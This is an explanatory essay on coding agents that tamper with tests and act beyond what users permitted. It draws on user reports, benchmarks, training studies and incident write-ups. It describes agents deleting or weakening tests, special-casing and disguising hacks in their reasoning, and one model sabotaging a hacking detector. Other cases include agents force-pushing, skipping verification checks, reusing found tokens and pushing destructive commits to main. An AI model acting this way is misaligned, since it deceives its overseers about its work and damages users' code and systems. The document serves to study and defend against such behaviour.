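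A user of the coding tool Cursor describes the resulting damage in the forum post *Agent/Model issues understanding the proper...precedence with unit test fixes*. The user had reviewed and approved the code that guards access to a web service, but its tests relied on badly designed mocks, which are stand-ins for other parts of the system. When the tests failed, the agent left the test cases alone, as a strict rule against editing them would require, and changed the correct security code to suit the mocks. This is one user's account, and the user says the problem happens often.

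"Never touch the tests" is therefore a proxy too, for something like "don't hide a fault". An agent can follow the rule exactly and still make the software worse.

No simple rule takes its place, because the failure message doesn't show whether the test or the code is wrong. Bhatta and colleagues note that a test that no longer compiles can be classed as obsolete, but a failed assertion may mean either an outdated test or a new bug. To tell which, somebody has to know what the program is supposed to do. The Cursor user reaches the same conclusion and suggests giving the agent access to the ticket that describes the requirement.

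Coding agents may remove too few tests in everyday work. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories. It estimates that, in a typical repository, 4.6% of test-only pull requests involving an agent deleted a test, compared with 8.1% of those that didn't involve an agent. The gap was smallest for tests linked to code that the same pull request changed, which suggests that agents delete tests mainly when a change forces them to. The figures cover only merged pull requests, so they exclude any deletions that reviewers rejected and can't show how often agents try to tamper with tests.

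The same paper cites a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which three coding agents could repair failing tests but did worst on outdated tests that still passed without checking the updated behaviour. The agent's loop explains this well, because a failing test adds an error message to the prompt, while an outdated test that passes adds nothing.

### The three deletions in Jesse's project

Jesse's three incidents were the same move at three sizes. Claude Code removed an assertion, then a file of tests, and then requested this command:

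```
rm -rf **/*test*
```

`rm` deletes, `-r` includes folders and their contents, and `-f` turns off confirmation prompts. The pattern matches any name containing the letters "test", which would include a file called `latest.json`. Three incidents are too few to establish a trend, even though they look like an escalation, and an agent normally starts a new session with no memory of the last.

His standing instructions likened one failing test to the failure of the project but set no penalty for a missing test. In terms of p and t, they strongly discouraged one kind of bad pair but did nothing to discourage the empty suite. Anyone can confirm this by reading the instructions, without relying on Claude Code's own explanation of the deletions.

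Jesse considered blocking edits to test files but decided this would be "counterproductive at best". He also avoided a plain prohibition because, in his experience, language models are bad at following rules that begin with "Don't" or "Never". Instead, he added a ranking: "The only thing worse than a failing test is a reduction in test coverage". Under this ranking, an agent that can't fix the code should leave the test failing rather than reduce coverage.

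He now advises people who write prompts to think of the model as "a lazy pedant". He suggests they ask how it could do what they technically asked and still miss what they wanted, and whether their wording is pushing it towards shortcuts. He says the experience also led to the tables of "rationalizations" in Superpowers, his collection of instructions for coding agents.

The advice is sensible whether or not it describes what happens inside the model. The word "lazy" suggests a wish to avoid effort, but the case can be explained without one. Deletion was the easiest way to satisfy the instructions, and an agent that tries hard to satisfy them could find it too.

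The new line is also a proxy. Programmers normally use "coverage" for the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Deleting or skipping a test often lowers coverage, but weakening an assertion doesn't, because the test still calls the function. Special-casing doesn't lower it either. Even Jesse's first incident, the missing assertion, might have left coverage unchanged. He reports that the deletions stopped altogether, so perhaps the model took "coverage" more loosely to mean how much the tests check.

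### Tests that can never fail

An agent can also produce a worthless clean run without removing anything. Asked to add tests for the discount function, it might write this:

```python
def test_discount_again():
    expected = apply_discount(50, percent=20)
    assert apply_discount(50, percent=20) == expected
```

The test compares the function with itself, so every version passes, including the buggy one, the correct one, and one that always returns zero. Adding the test to t therefore rules out no programs.

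Here the agent fails to create evidence that the user asked for, which is harder to notice than tampering, which destroys evidence the user already had. The diff contains only new lines, the number of tests goes up, and coverage may rise too, since the function does run.

The blog post *The Test the Agent Wrote That Tests Nothing* offers a plausible explanation. People usually write a test with a possible bug in mind, whereas an agent often starts from the finished code and writes assertions that match what the code currently does. If the code is wrong, the expected values are wrong in the same way. The post also cites excessive mocking, where a stand-in returns exactly what the code expects and the test never runs the real component. An agent can do all this without trying to hide a fault, since no test was failing when it began.

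It is less clear whether agents do this more than people. Milanese and colleagues counted new tests with no oracle, meaning no explicit check that could make the test fail when the code's behaviour is wrong. Such a test fails only if the code crashes. In pull requests involving an agent, 6.4% of the tests had no oracle, compared with 10.6% in those from people alone. They also detected no difference in how often tests created mocks, though that estimate was imprecise. But the count of tests without an oracle would miss `test_discount_again`, because it contains an assertion.

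Mutation testing can catch tests like the discount one, which compares the function with itself. A tool makes small deliberate errors in the program, such as replacing a minus sign with a plus, and runs the suite after each one. If every test still passes, no test depends on the part that the tool changed. The discount test would still pass after any such error that doesn't crash the program.

A test that accompanies a repair can be checked more easily by running it on the unrepaired program, where it should fail. The Qwen Team builds this check into its training tasks, whose tests must fail on the buggy version of a project and pass on the repaired one. A test with a wrong expected value can still meet both conditions if the reference repair contains the same mistake.

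## How often models tamper with tests, and how training leads to it

The number of passing runs doesn't show how often agents tamper with tests. Researchers instead set tasks that nobody can pass honestly, or hold back some tests and run them after the agent has finished.

### Tasks with no honest pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2026) built impossible tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short contest problems, and SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from large projects. A language model altered the tests so that they contradicted each task's written description. In the "one-off" version, it changed a single expected value so that, for example, a function that should return 4 had to return 5. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the correct assertion and added a wrong one beside it.

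The agents could read and edit the tests. They could submit up to ten times, and after each failure they saw which tests had failed. Their instructions told them to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that obeyed would fail every task, so an agent's cheating rate is the share of tasks it passed.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting ones, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%, and the average over all eight models was 38%. The models cheated much less on contest problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions. All eight models now have successors, so these figures describe the agents of 2025.

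The models' methods differed by company. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, test edits made up more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 mixed test edits with special-casing and with code that made the comparison return true. Zhong and colleagues infer that model size is unlikely to be the only cause, but they did not investigate where the behaviour comes from. More capable models generally cheated more, although Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

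### Wording, access and a way to stop

These rates come from prompts that Zhong and colleagues had tuned to discourage cheating. They also compared four prompts on the conflicting contest problems, all of which forbade editing the tests. With either of the two loosest prompts, which didn't mention faulty tests, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of tasks. The strictest instructed the agent to stop if a test was wrong, explain the fault, and not write code to fit the faulty test. With that prompt, GPT-5's rate fell from a high of 92% to 1%, and o3's fell to 33%.

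Only one of the two loose prompts included an instruction to pass all the tests, yet both produced high rates, so dropping that instruction was not enough. The strictest prompt added an instruction for cases where the tests and the description disagree, much as Jesse's ranking specified what Claude Code should prefer when it couldn't make a test pass.

The wording of the instructions had less effect in large projects. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

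In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, impossible contest problems. It cheated on 27% of them, and on 2% when the prompt listed principles against reward hacking (earning a high score in ways that defeat its purpose). They also lowered the rate to between 0 and 3% by adjusting the model's internal activations as it worked. They tested only one model, and they expect written principles to become less effective in long sessions, partly because the harness may compact the conversation.

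Hiding the tests reduced cheating in *ImpossibleBench* to almost nothing, but it also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only hurt performance less. It worked well for Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it did not stop special-casing.

Zhong and colleagues also let agents end a run by submitting a short phrase that asked for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. The original instructions already told agents to stop if they found a faulty test. But the harness required a fixed number of turns, so an agent that stopped to explain the fault still had turns left to use and a failure report in its prompt. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised cheating on its own, from an average of 33% to 38% across all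 models.

### Tasks that an agent can solve

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) mostly used tasks that have honest solutions. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and gave each agent a folder containing the problem, a file for its answer, the test cases and the script that runs them. The agent could edit everything in the folder. Without telling the agent, they held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten, to run afterwards. They also checked for edits to the test files, had language models judge each solution, and reviewed suspicious cases by hand.

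On the 145 problems with clear descriptions and correct tests, the three commercial agents behaved as follows:

| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Special-cased the tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Modified a test file | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted a test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
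| Used a shortcut that works for many inputs | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

Gemini deleted test files only after its solution had passed, and the solutions were correct. Gabor and colleagues think that training had taught it to clean up its own test files. The deletions gained it nothing, so they don't count as tampering, but a user who wanted to keep the tests would still have lost them. Counting deleted files alone would have made Gemini look like the worst offender.

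The other nine problems had tests that rejected some valid answers or contradicted the description. Codex special-cased the tests on four of these, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. All three underlying models now have successors.

Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Gabor and colleagues cite Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports results on coding tasks prone to reward hacking. Sonnet 4 failed the held-back tests 5% of the time and triggered Anthropic's hacking classifier 14% of the time. Both figures were 1% for Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic has not released the tasks, and it is unclear whether the 5% is a share of all runs or only of those that passed the visible tests. For OpenAI's GPT-5, Gabor and colleagues cite the independent evaluator METR, which found reward hacking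 in 18 of 789 runs, or 2.3%.

They also tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a standard harness. They found no significant trend over time across all companies, but reward hacking declined among successive Anthropic reasoning models. They caution that the problem set stayed the same while the models improved, so hacking may have moved to harder tasks instead of becoming rarer.

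### From impossible tasks to ordinary ones

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of impossible tasks and special-cased 0.7% of EvilGenie's clear problems. Both can be true of the same model, because an agent always gets stuck on an impossible task and only sometimes on an ordinary one. If agents tamper mainly when stuck, then roughly:

tampering rate on ordinary tasks = share of tasks where the agent gets stuck × share of those where it tampers

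A hypothetical agent that gets stuck on 4% of tasks and tampers with the tests in half of those cases tampers on 2% of tasks overall. *ImpossibleBench* measures only how often an agent tampers once it is stuck. An agent that programs better will get stuck less often, so it will tamper less often overall even if it is just as likely to tamper once stuck.

Even the second share may not carry over, because a wrong test is a different obstacle from a difficult bug. In one of the *ImpossibleBench* runs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 fixed the bug correctly and then met an altered assertion. It recognized that the assertion was wrong, confirmed this with a separate script, reversed the assertion and reported the change in its summary. This broke an explicit instruction to stop, so it counts as cheating, but it is not as bad as deleting a valid test because the agent can't find the bug. The user would have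 ended up with a correct program and a correct test, and Gabor and colleagues consider such repairs arguably desirable.

EvilGenie offers a small test of whether a model's hacking rate on faulty problems predicts its rate on clear ones. In the standard harness, Claude Sonnet 3.7 stood out for hacking the clear problems, while o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher hacking rates on the problems with faulty or overly strict tests. A model's rank on one kind of problem therefore poorly predicted its rank on the other, but this could easily be noise because there were only about nine faulty problems.

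Models also appear to use the same methods when an honest solution exists. Zhong and colleagues ran a monitor on successful attempts at the unaltered tasks and read some of the attempts it flagged. Most of those they read were real cheating, including edited tests and special-casing. The rates on impossible tasks are therefore best read as measuring what a model does once it gets stuck, and a user's risk depends heavily on how often wrong tests or rigid instructions leave the agent stuck.

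### Finding it in finished work

A language model can review an agent's work for tampering, but tampering is much easier to catch on short problems. Claude models acting as monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on the impossible contest problems. On the SWE-bench versions, Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57 to 65%.

The monitors missed some cheating that came with a plausible explanation. In one task, Opus 4.1 was asked to replace outdated setting names in the web framework Django. It first gave priority to the new name, as the task required. After the altered test failed, it gave priority to the old name and called this backward compatibility, which the monitor accepted.

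In EvilGenie, GPT-5 as a judge raised one false alarm on the clear problems and missed no known cases. That result rests on only 12 confirmed cases among the 308 solutions Gabor and colleagues used to compare judges. The held-back tests were less reliable. Three of Claude's shortcuts passed all of them, and some legitimate solutions failed one because they were slow or missed an unusual input.

In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write new tests for each submission after the coding agent has finished. One agent lists the requirements in the task description and writes tests for those that the submission may violate. It keeps a test only if the official solution passes it. If the submission then fails, a second agent checks that the description asked for the behaviour being tested. Yao and colleagues applied this method to 4,487 passing runs by recent models, including Claude Opus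 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that 34.4% violated a requirement. The share was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that developers had screened, and 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, a collection of very long tasks.

The 34.4% includes both tricks and ordinary oversights, so it is not a tampering rate. One submission cut a compressed file short to pass a size check, which made the file invalid. Another mishandled the unusual case where a list is assigned to itself. Both passed the official tests and violated the description, but only the first looks like an attempt to pass a test without doing the task correctly.

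### The arithmetic of reward

Suppose that, in reinforcement learning, a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, that an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and that tampering always yields a pass. The developer catches a share *c* of the tampering and scores it zero. The expected scores are:

honest attempt = 0.3

tampering = 1 − c

If honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, training favours tampering unless the developer catches more than 70% of it. A monitor that caught 65%, the best result on the impossible SWE-bench tasks, would leave tampering with an expected score of 0.35, compared with 0.3 for honest work. If honest attempts succeed only 5% of the time, the developer has to catch more than 95% of tampering.

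This assumes that the agent chooses one approach at the start. In practice, a coding agent can try an honest repair first and tamper only if the tests fail. A failed repair scores zero anyway, so tampering at that point can't lower the score. The agent's expected score becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − c). Even if the developer catches 90% of the tampering, that comes to 0.37, again better than the 0.3 from honest repair alone.

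To remove this advantage, the developer has to score detected tampering lower than honest failure. If detected tampering scores −1 and c is the share of tampering the developer catches, tampering after a failed attempt has an expected score of (1 − c) − c, or 1 − 2c. That is below the 0 for honest failure when the developer catches more than half of the tampering.

Many training methods also compare several attempts at the same task, which can magnify the effect of a single tampered pass. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, describe how Microsoft Research trained a small coding model this way. The model makes eight attempts at each task, and training weights each attempt by its advantage:

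advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If all eight attempts at a task fail, they have the same score and the model learns nothing from them. If one of them tampers undetected and passes, the average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the tampered attempt has an advantage of about 2.6. On an easier task where four of eight attempts pass honestly, each pass has an advantage of only 1, so training reinforces it less than the single tampered pass on the task the model couldn't solve.

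### What developers see in their own training

The assumption that tampering always passes is too generous, at least in environments that the developer has secured. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team used an automated review to classify what a model called Qwen-Turbo did on its training tasks. The review looked for seven kinds of behaviour that could earn a pass without a legitimate repair:

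| Behaviour | What the agent does | Share of runs | Pass rate of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-test overfitting | Tailors code to the tests it can see | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Repository-history mining | Searches the project's Git history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Evaluator-aware patching | Chooses changes by reasoning about how the grader works | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | Changes the settings or environment in which tests run | 8.25% | 41.47% |
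| External fix lookup | Searches online for information about the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Solution artifact retrieval | Obtains a copy of the finished fix | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Test-oracle tampering | Changes the tests or their expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |

Qwen-Turbo passed 59.99% of the time overall, so runs with either kind of tampering did worse than average. The most likely reasons are that agents tamper more on tasks they are already failing and that the Qwen Team had closed several loopholes beforehand. The table doesn't show how much each contributed. If tampering passes 47% of the time and honest work 30%, the developer needs to catch 37% of tampering to make honest work the better choice from the start.

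Obtaining the finished fix was more rewarding, with a pass rate of 72.34%. The Qwen Team therefore added a monitor that examined each run during reinforcement learning and penalised suspicious steps, most of them attempts to find the official solution. It compared training with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench:

| Average result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
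| Passed with no flagged behaviour | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with flagged behaviour | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Total passed | 68.79% | 61.09% |

On test results alone, the unmonitored model does better by almost eight percentage points. Its legitimate results also got much worse late in training, even though its overall pass rate could keep rising. A developer who looked only at that rate could have thought the model was improving.

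The monitor was used both to train the model and to judge which results were legitimate, so some of the improvement may come from shortcuts it missed. The Qwen Team tried to limit this by regularly having another agent review new runs and adding any shortcuts it found to the monitor's list.

Kim and colleagues instead made tampering useless by having the harness restore any test that would decide FrogNano's score if the model had edited it. An automated search flagged 21.3% of runs as suspicious, and at least two of three language models confirmed 2.5% as attempted hacks, mostly weakened tests. None of the attempts succeeded, and the rate never exceeded 3% as the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.1% to 61.5%.

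The attempts didn't disappear, which is consistent with the scoring. Unsuccessful runs all scored zero, so training gave the model no reason to prefer an honest failure to a failed hack. There was no comparison run in which edited tests counted, so we can't tell how much the rate would have risen under that scoring.

### When the model learns more than the hack

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues examined whether rewarded shortcuts stay confined to tests. They taught a pretrained model about several ways to fool a test runner, either through invented documents added to its training or through the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where those methods worked.

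The model learned to hack, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals while presenting itself as well behaved. When MacDiarmid and colleagues had it work in Claude Code on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of runs. Further safety training on ordinary conversations improved its behaviour in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

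One remedy was to tell the model in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable in that setting, a technique called inoculation prompting. Most of the wider misconduct disappeared, but the model still learned to hack, so the technique does not protect the tests. The proposed explanation is that a model rewarded for something it associates with cheating may become more inclined to other bad conduct. On this account, inoculation works because hacking no longer implies a willingness to break rules when the prompt permits it.

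Forbidding the hack is the more obvious approach. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, using a similar setup with four smaller open-weight models. The models were trained on scores from a test runner they could fool, while a stricter evaluator checked the same programs without affecting the score. In runs where the prompt explained the hacks, the training score rose while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the hacking but didn't prevent it.

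When models were told not to use the hacks but did so anyway, their written reasoning often hid the hack or presented it as legitimate. One model could identify the methods as reward hacks when asked, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking. In other runs, the models learned about the methods from training documents, and the prompt mentioned neither the hacks nor any ban. In those runs, the reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of the hacks by the two Qwen models and nearly all of those by Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Developers who rely on the reasoning to find hacks could therefore miss many of them, even if they never told the model to avoid them.

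Hacks can also spread through code that another agent reads. Hu and colleagues gave models ten programs, written by a model that had learned to hack in training, as references for a new task. Claude Opus 4.7 then produced a confirmed hack in 84.9% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. These rates measure imitation after one kind of exposure, not how often the models hack unprompted. They suggest that tampered tests left in a project could influence the next agent to work on it.

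MacDiarmid's and Hu's teams both gave their models knowledge of specific hacks and then trained them in environments where those hacks worked. Their results show what can happen when a model knows an exploit and training keeps rewarding it, but not how often that happens in commercial training, where developers try to close such loopholes. The hacks were more blatant than most test tampering, since they made the test runner report success for programs that didn't work. A model rewarded for occasionally loosening an assertion might not generalise in the same way. Neither study traces a particular deletion, such as those in Jesse's project, to training, although training that rewarded passing tests could have made such deletions more likely.

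## What a request permits: pushes to main and other unrequested acts

Deleting a test to get a clean run works against what the user wants, but an agent that pushes a correct fix straight to main may be doing something the user never allowed even while delivering exactly what they want.

The scope of a request is the set of actions it permits, including those the user did not state. An overeager action serves the user's goal but falls outside that scope. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes such behaviour as neither malicious nor a policy violation in the traditional sense. The agent completes an authorised task but also does things nobody requested.

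### Scope in symbols

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, define the idea formally. They write A for the set of actions that a prompt authorises, "explicitly or implicitly", and Σ for the state of the agent's environment, meaning its files, running programs, network connections and Git data. In slightly simplified notation, an action *op* is overeager if

op ∉ A and (write(op) ≠ ∅ or read(op) ∩ R ≠ ∅)

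Here write(op) is what the action changes in Σ, and read(op) is what it reads there. R is a predefined list of sensitive places, such as the folder with a user's login keys and the command history. So an overeager action is one outside the permitted set that either changes something or reads something sensitive.

An agent that reads an unrelated README file isn't overeager by this definition, because it changes nothing and the file isn't on the list. An agent that writes that it would like to delete a folder but doesn't delete it isn't overeager either.

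The formula has no term for the user's goal. Qu and colleagues add it by describing overeager actions as "goal-reasonable" steps that the user never sanctioned. Without that description, the formula would also cover an agent that deleted files because an attacker's message told it to.

A request can permit acts it doesn't mention. A user who writes "fix the discount function" hasn't mentioned opening the file, editing it or running the tests, but clearly permits all three. In their experiments, Qu and colleagues write down the forbidden actions for each scenario before the agent starts. They acknowledge that this works only where somebody can list the boundaries in advance. *SNARE* (2026) later adopted their notion of overeager behaviour.

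### Serving a goal and having permission

An agent can complete a task and still exceed what the user permitted. In one of Qu and colleagues' scenarios, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a small folder containing two project files, two junk files and `.env.old`, a backup with the only copy of a live system's credentials. A careful agent would delete the junk files and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, deleted all five files. It would still have passed a benchmark that checked only whether the junk files were gone.

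Deleting the backup did make the folder tidier, but the user presumably also wanted the live system to keep working. People mention only the goal they want help with, and knowing that goal doesn't entitle an agent to sacrifice the others. Some things, such as a colleague's branch, aren't the user's to offer. Almost anything could help with a goal like "get this deployed", including borrowing someone else's password. If being useful were enough to make an act permissible, an ambitious request would permit far more than a modest one, without the user having agreed to any of it.

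Anthropic applies this distinction in auto mode. The classifier decides whether the user authorised an action, and a connection with the user's goal isn't enough. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Without the user's messages, the classifier is too strict. The engineers tried a version that was given only the agent's commands, and it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

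### What a push to main takes away

Suppose an agent has repaired the shop's discount function. If it pushes the repair to a separate branch, nothing changes for anyone else until someone merges it. If it pushes to main, the team loses its chance to review the code first. Colleagues can still read the change afterwards, but by then others may have copied it and built on it.

The team may also lose its chance to stop a release. When a service automatically deploys changes to main, the merge is often the last human decision before the software reaches users, and a direct push skips it. Reverting the commit later doesn't undo any orders that customers placed at a wrong price in the meantime.

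A force-push can remove other people's work from a shared branch. Suppose main holds commits A, B and C, and a colleague wrote B and C. If an agent that started from A and added D force-pushes, main will hold only A and D. The colleague may still have B and C on their own computer, but Git doesn't warn them that the commits are gone from main.

The Karakun developer saw an agent take this risk two weeks after the incident with the emptied branches. The agent tried the cautious variant of a force-push, and Git rejected it because the agent's record of the server's branch was out of date. The agent immediately retried with a plain force-push, without checking what had changed. Nothing was lost, because the push replaced only the agent's own earlier commit.

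All these losses are smaller for someone who works alone, because a direct push skips very little if the same person would have written, reviewed and merged the change anyway. Karakun's developer had reasoned this way about the two personal, non-critical repositories in the main incident.

### How a unit test emptied two branches

The incident went through these steps, according to Karakun:

1. The developer asked Claude Code, running the Opus 5 model in auto mode, for a script to clean up a build configuration file. The file was in YAML, a common format for settings. The script had a bug that made it write invalid YAML.
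2. The agent wrote a unit test for the script. To check a piece of code, a test has to load it, and this script carried out its whole job as soon as another program loaded it. The test therefore ran the script for real.
3. The script copied two repositories, wrote the invalid YAML into them, committed the result and pushed it to both main branches.
4. The agent noticed that a build was failing and tried to undo the broken commits. It worked from shallow clones, which are copies of a repository that contain only the latest commit. Git reverses a commit by comparing it with the one before. With no earlier commit available, Git treated the broken commit as the one that had created every file, so reversing it meant deleting every file.
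5. The agent had used an option that prepares a reversal without committing it, which leaves time to inspect the result. It committed without looking and pushed. This deleted 151 files from one main branch and 723 from the other.
6. One of the deletions started a production deployment. The build failed, so the old website stayed up.
7. The agent switched to full copies of the repositories, restored all the files and then told the developer what had happened. It hadn't noticed the deployment.

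Git reported success throughout, and auto mode let every command run. According to the developer, this happened because each command looked ordinary by itself and the danger came from the state of the repositories and the order of the steps.

Whether the agent was overeager depends on which push we mean and on what we count as a single action. A request for a script reasonably includes permission to test it. If the action is "run the new test", it belongs to A, and the first push was an honest mistake about what the test would do. But if we count everything the command set off as one action, it includes two pushes that went far beyond testing. The formula doesn't specify which description to use. The first seems fairer to the agent, which apparently thought the test was harmless, because running a harmless test would have been fine.

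The attempted repair is harder to excuse because the agent knew by then that its work had damaged two main branches, and it pushed to both again without telling the developer. The developer was available to decide whether the agent should make the repair, and might have insisted on reviewing the changes before they were pushed, though one could argue that an agent needs no permission to fix its own mistakes. The developer has since added a standing instruction that an agent must report such damage before repairing it.

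The original flaw may have been unusual. The developer later reran the task five times in throwaway repositories without special rules, and each time the agent wrote a script that a test could load safely.

### Five cases from Anthropic's log

Anthropic's engineers keep an internal log of agents' misbehaviour. The log records that an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to a computing cluster, and that agents tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a live database. The engineers have published five adapted examples of what auto mode should block.

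A user said "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The instruction permits deleting some branches but doesn't specify which. Git keeps branches both on the user's machine and on the server, and the user may have meant only the local ones. "Old" might mean already merged, or only untouched for months, in which case a branch may hold unfinished work. The agent was free to list the branches and propose which ones to delete, but it needed an answer from the user before deleting any from the server, because the request was vague and the deletion destructive.

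When a user said "cancel my job", the agent chose the job with the closest name. "My job" means one job that the user owns, so the agent could look up the user's jobs and, if there was exactly one, cancel it. A similar name doesn't show who owns a job, and this user couldn't have permitted the agent to cancel someone else's, however they worded the request. The current default rules are similar. According to Anthropic, auto mode lets an agent delete jobs that it created earlier in the same session, and blocks changes to a shared cluster that go beyond what the user named.

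Another agent ran a deployment command that failed a preliminary check, then ran it again with an option that skips verification. Assuming the user had asked for the deployment, they had asked for a normal one, in which a failed check stops the release. The agent could have investigated and fixed the failure within the scope of the request, but skipping the check gave the user something they hadn't requested. Karakun's agent did much the same when it force-pushed after a push was rejected, as did Meiklejohn's when it overrode failing CI checks to get a fix into production. All three agents treated the failed check or rejected push as a technical obstacle, although someone had presumably set up these safeguards to make people stop.

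The fourth agent hit a login error partway through a task and searched settings files for other access tokens. It changed nothing, so a definition of overeager action that covers only changes would miss this case. The definition needs a separate condition for sensitive reads. People issue a token for a particular purpose, and an agent that finds one in a file could log in with it but doesn't know whether anyone has agreed to that.

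In the remaining case, an agent prepared a command to share a script for debugging by uploading it to GitHub Gist, a service for publishing code snippets. The user wanted the debugging done but may have considered the script confidential. Deleting the upload afterwards wouldn't remove any copies other people had made.

### Unverified reports from users

Users outside these companies describe similar behaviour, though nobody has independently checked their accounts. In the forum post *Agent began pushing code without permission*, a Cursor user reports the agent committed and pushed changes without a prompt or approval. Ten minutes earlier, the user had requested a commit and push and clicked a button to authorise it. The user says neither the settings nor the model had changed in between.

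A reply on behalf of Cursor asked about the user's settings for running commands automatically, because some let Git commands run without confirmation. The exchange doesn't establish the cause. A permissive setting would explain why nothing stopped the push, but not why the agent attempted it. The agent may have taken the previous push to mean that pushing was part of the routine. Birkett's account of the documentation file on main is similar, except that Birkett had a written rule against it.

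### Hard cases

Recognising a dangerous command seems easier than recognising consent. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but then classified something in the conversation as permission. People also find scope difficult to judge. When two annotators independently labelled the same 50 runs for Qu and colleagues, one marked 15 as overeager and the other 19.

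Qu and colleagues count an agent's push to main as out of scope and a push to a feature branch as acceptable, which suits a team that uses pull requests. But some teams always push finished work straight to main. On such a team, "fix this bug and ship it" would permit the push, and an agent that stopped at a separate branch would leave the job unfinished. An agent can learn this custom from the project's history, but not whether the team wants agents to follow it. Karakun's developer had pushed small changes to main for convenience and accepted the risk of an occasional bad one, but decided after the incident that this trade-off no longer made sense once an agent was doing the pushing.

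Anthropic has instead loosened its rules on pushes. Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) reports that when auto mode appeared in March 2026, its rules still sent commits to a new feature branch instead of main. Claude Code 2.1.203 allowed routine pushes to main, and version 2.1.211 allowed pushes to any branch of the current repository. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.212* (2026) dates the next version to 16 July, so the change took less than four months.

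As an exception, the classifier still judges each push to a non-default branch individually if the branch's name marks it as a release target, such as `production`. Such a branch can therefore get closer scrutiny than main, even in a project that deploys its website from main.

These defaults determine what the harness will stop, not what a user has permitted. A user who never read the release notes gave no new permission when the defaults changed in July. The change also creates a practical problem for researchers, because "the agent pushed to main and auto mode allowed it" means something different before and after July.

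An earlier approval is weak evidence that the user consents to later actions of the same kind. If the Cursor agent did rely on the previous push, it made the same error Anthropic found in its classifier, which sometimes allowed an action because the user had approved a similar one before. Anthropic's engineers say that "one approval isn't a pattern". A user who approves a push approves the changes in it, and ten minutes later the agent may have new changes that the user has never seen.

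The click may not have meant much, because of approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, higher than the company's earlier figure of 93%. Still, a user who has approved the same harmless command twenty times probably wants the agent to stop asking. Claude Code lets users add a rule that always allows a particular command, and such a rule is much better evidence of standing consent than a series of clicks.

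Prohibitions last longer than approvals. According to Anthropic, when a user has told the agent to wait for a review before deploying, the ban still holds even if the agent judges that the review is over. This asymmetry is sensible, because asking for permission again takes a moment and an unwanted release may do a great deal of harm.

An agent may also decline to act on very broad consent. After the incident, Karakun's developer installed a program that stops agents from pushing to main, with an override reserved for the developer. The developer then simulated an emergency twelve times. Some runs included a message that the developer was on a flight and couldn't be reached, and that the agent had full authority. The agent never used the override. In one reply, it reasoned that such a general authorisation didn't seem to cover a safeguard designed to withstand it. This was a careful reading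 of the message, but a user who really was on a flight with a broken website might have wanted the agent to use the override.

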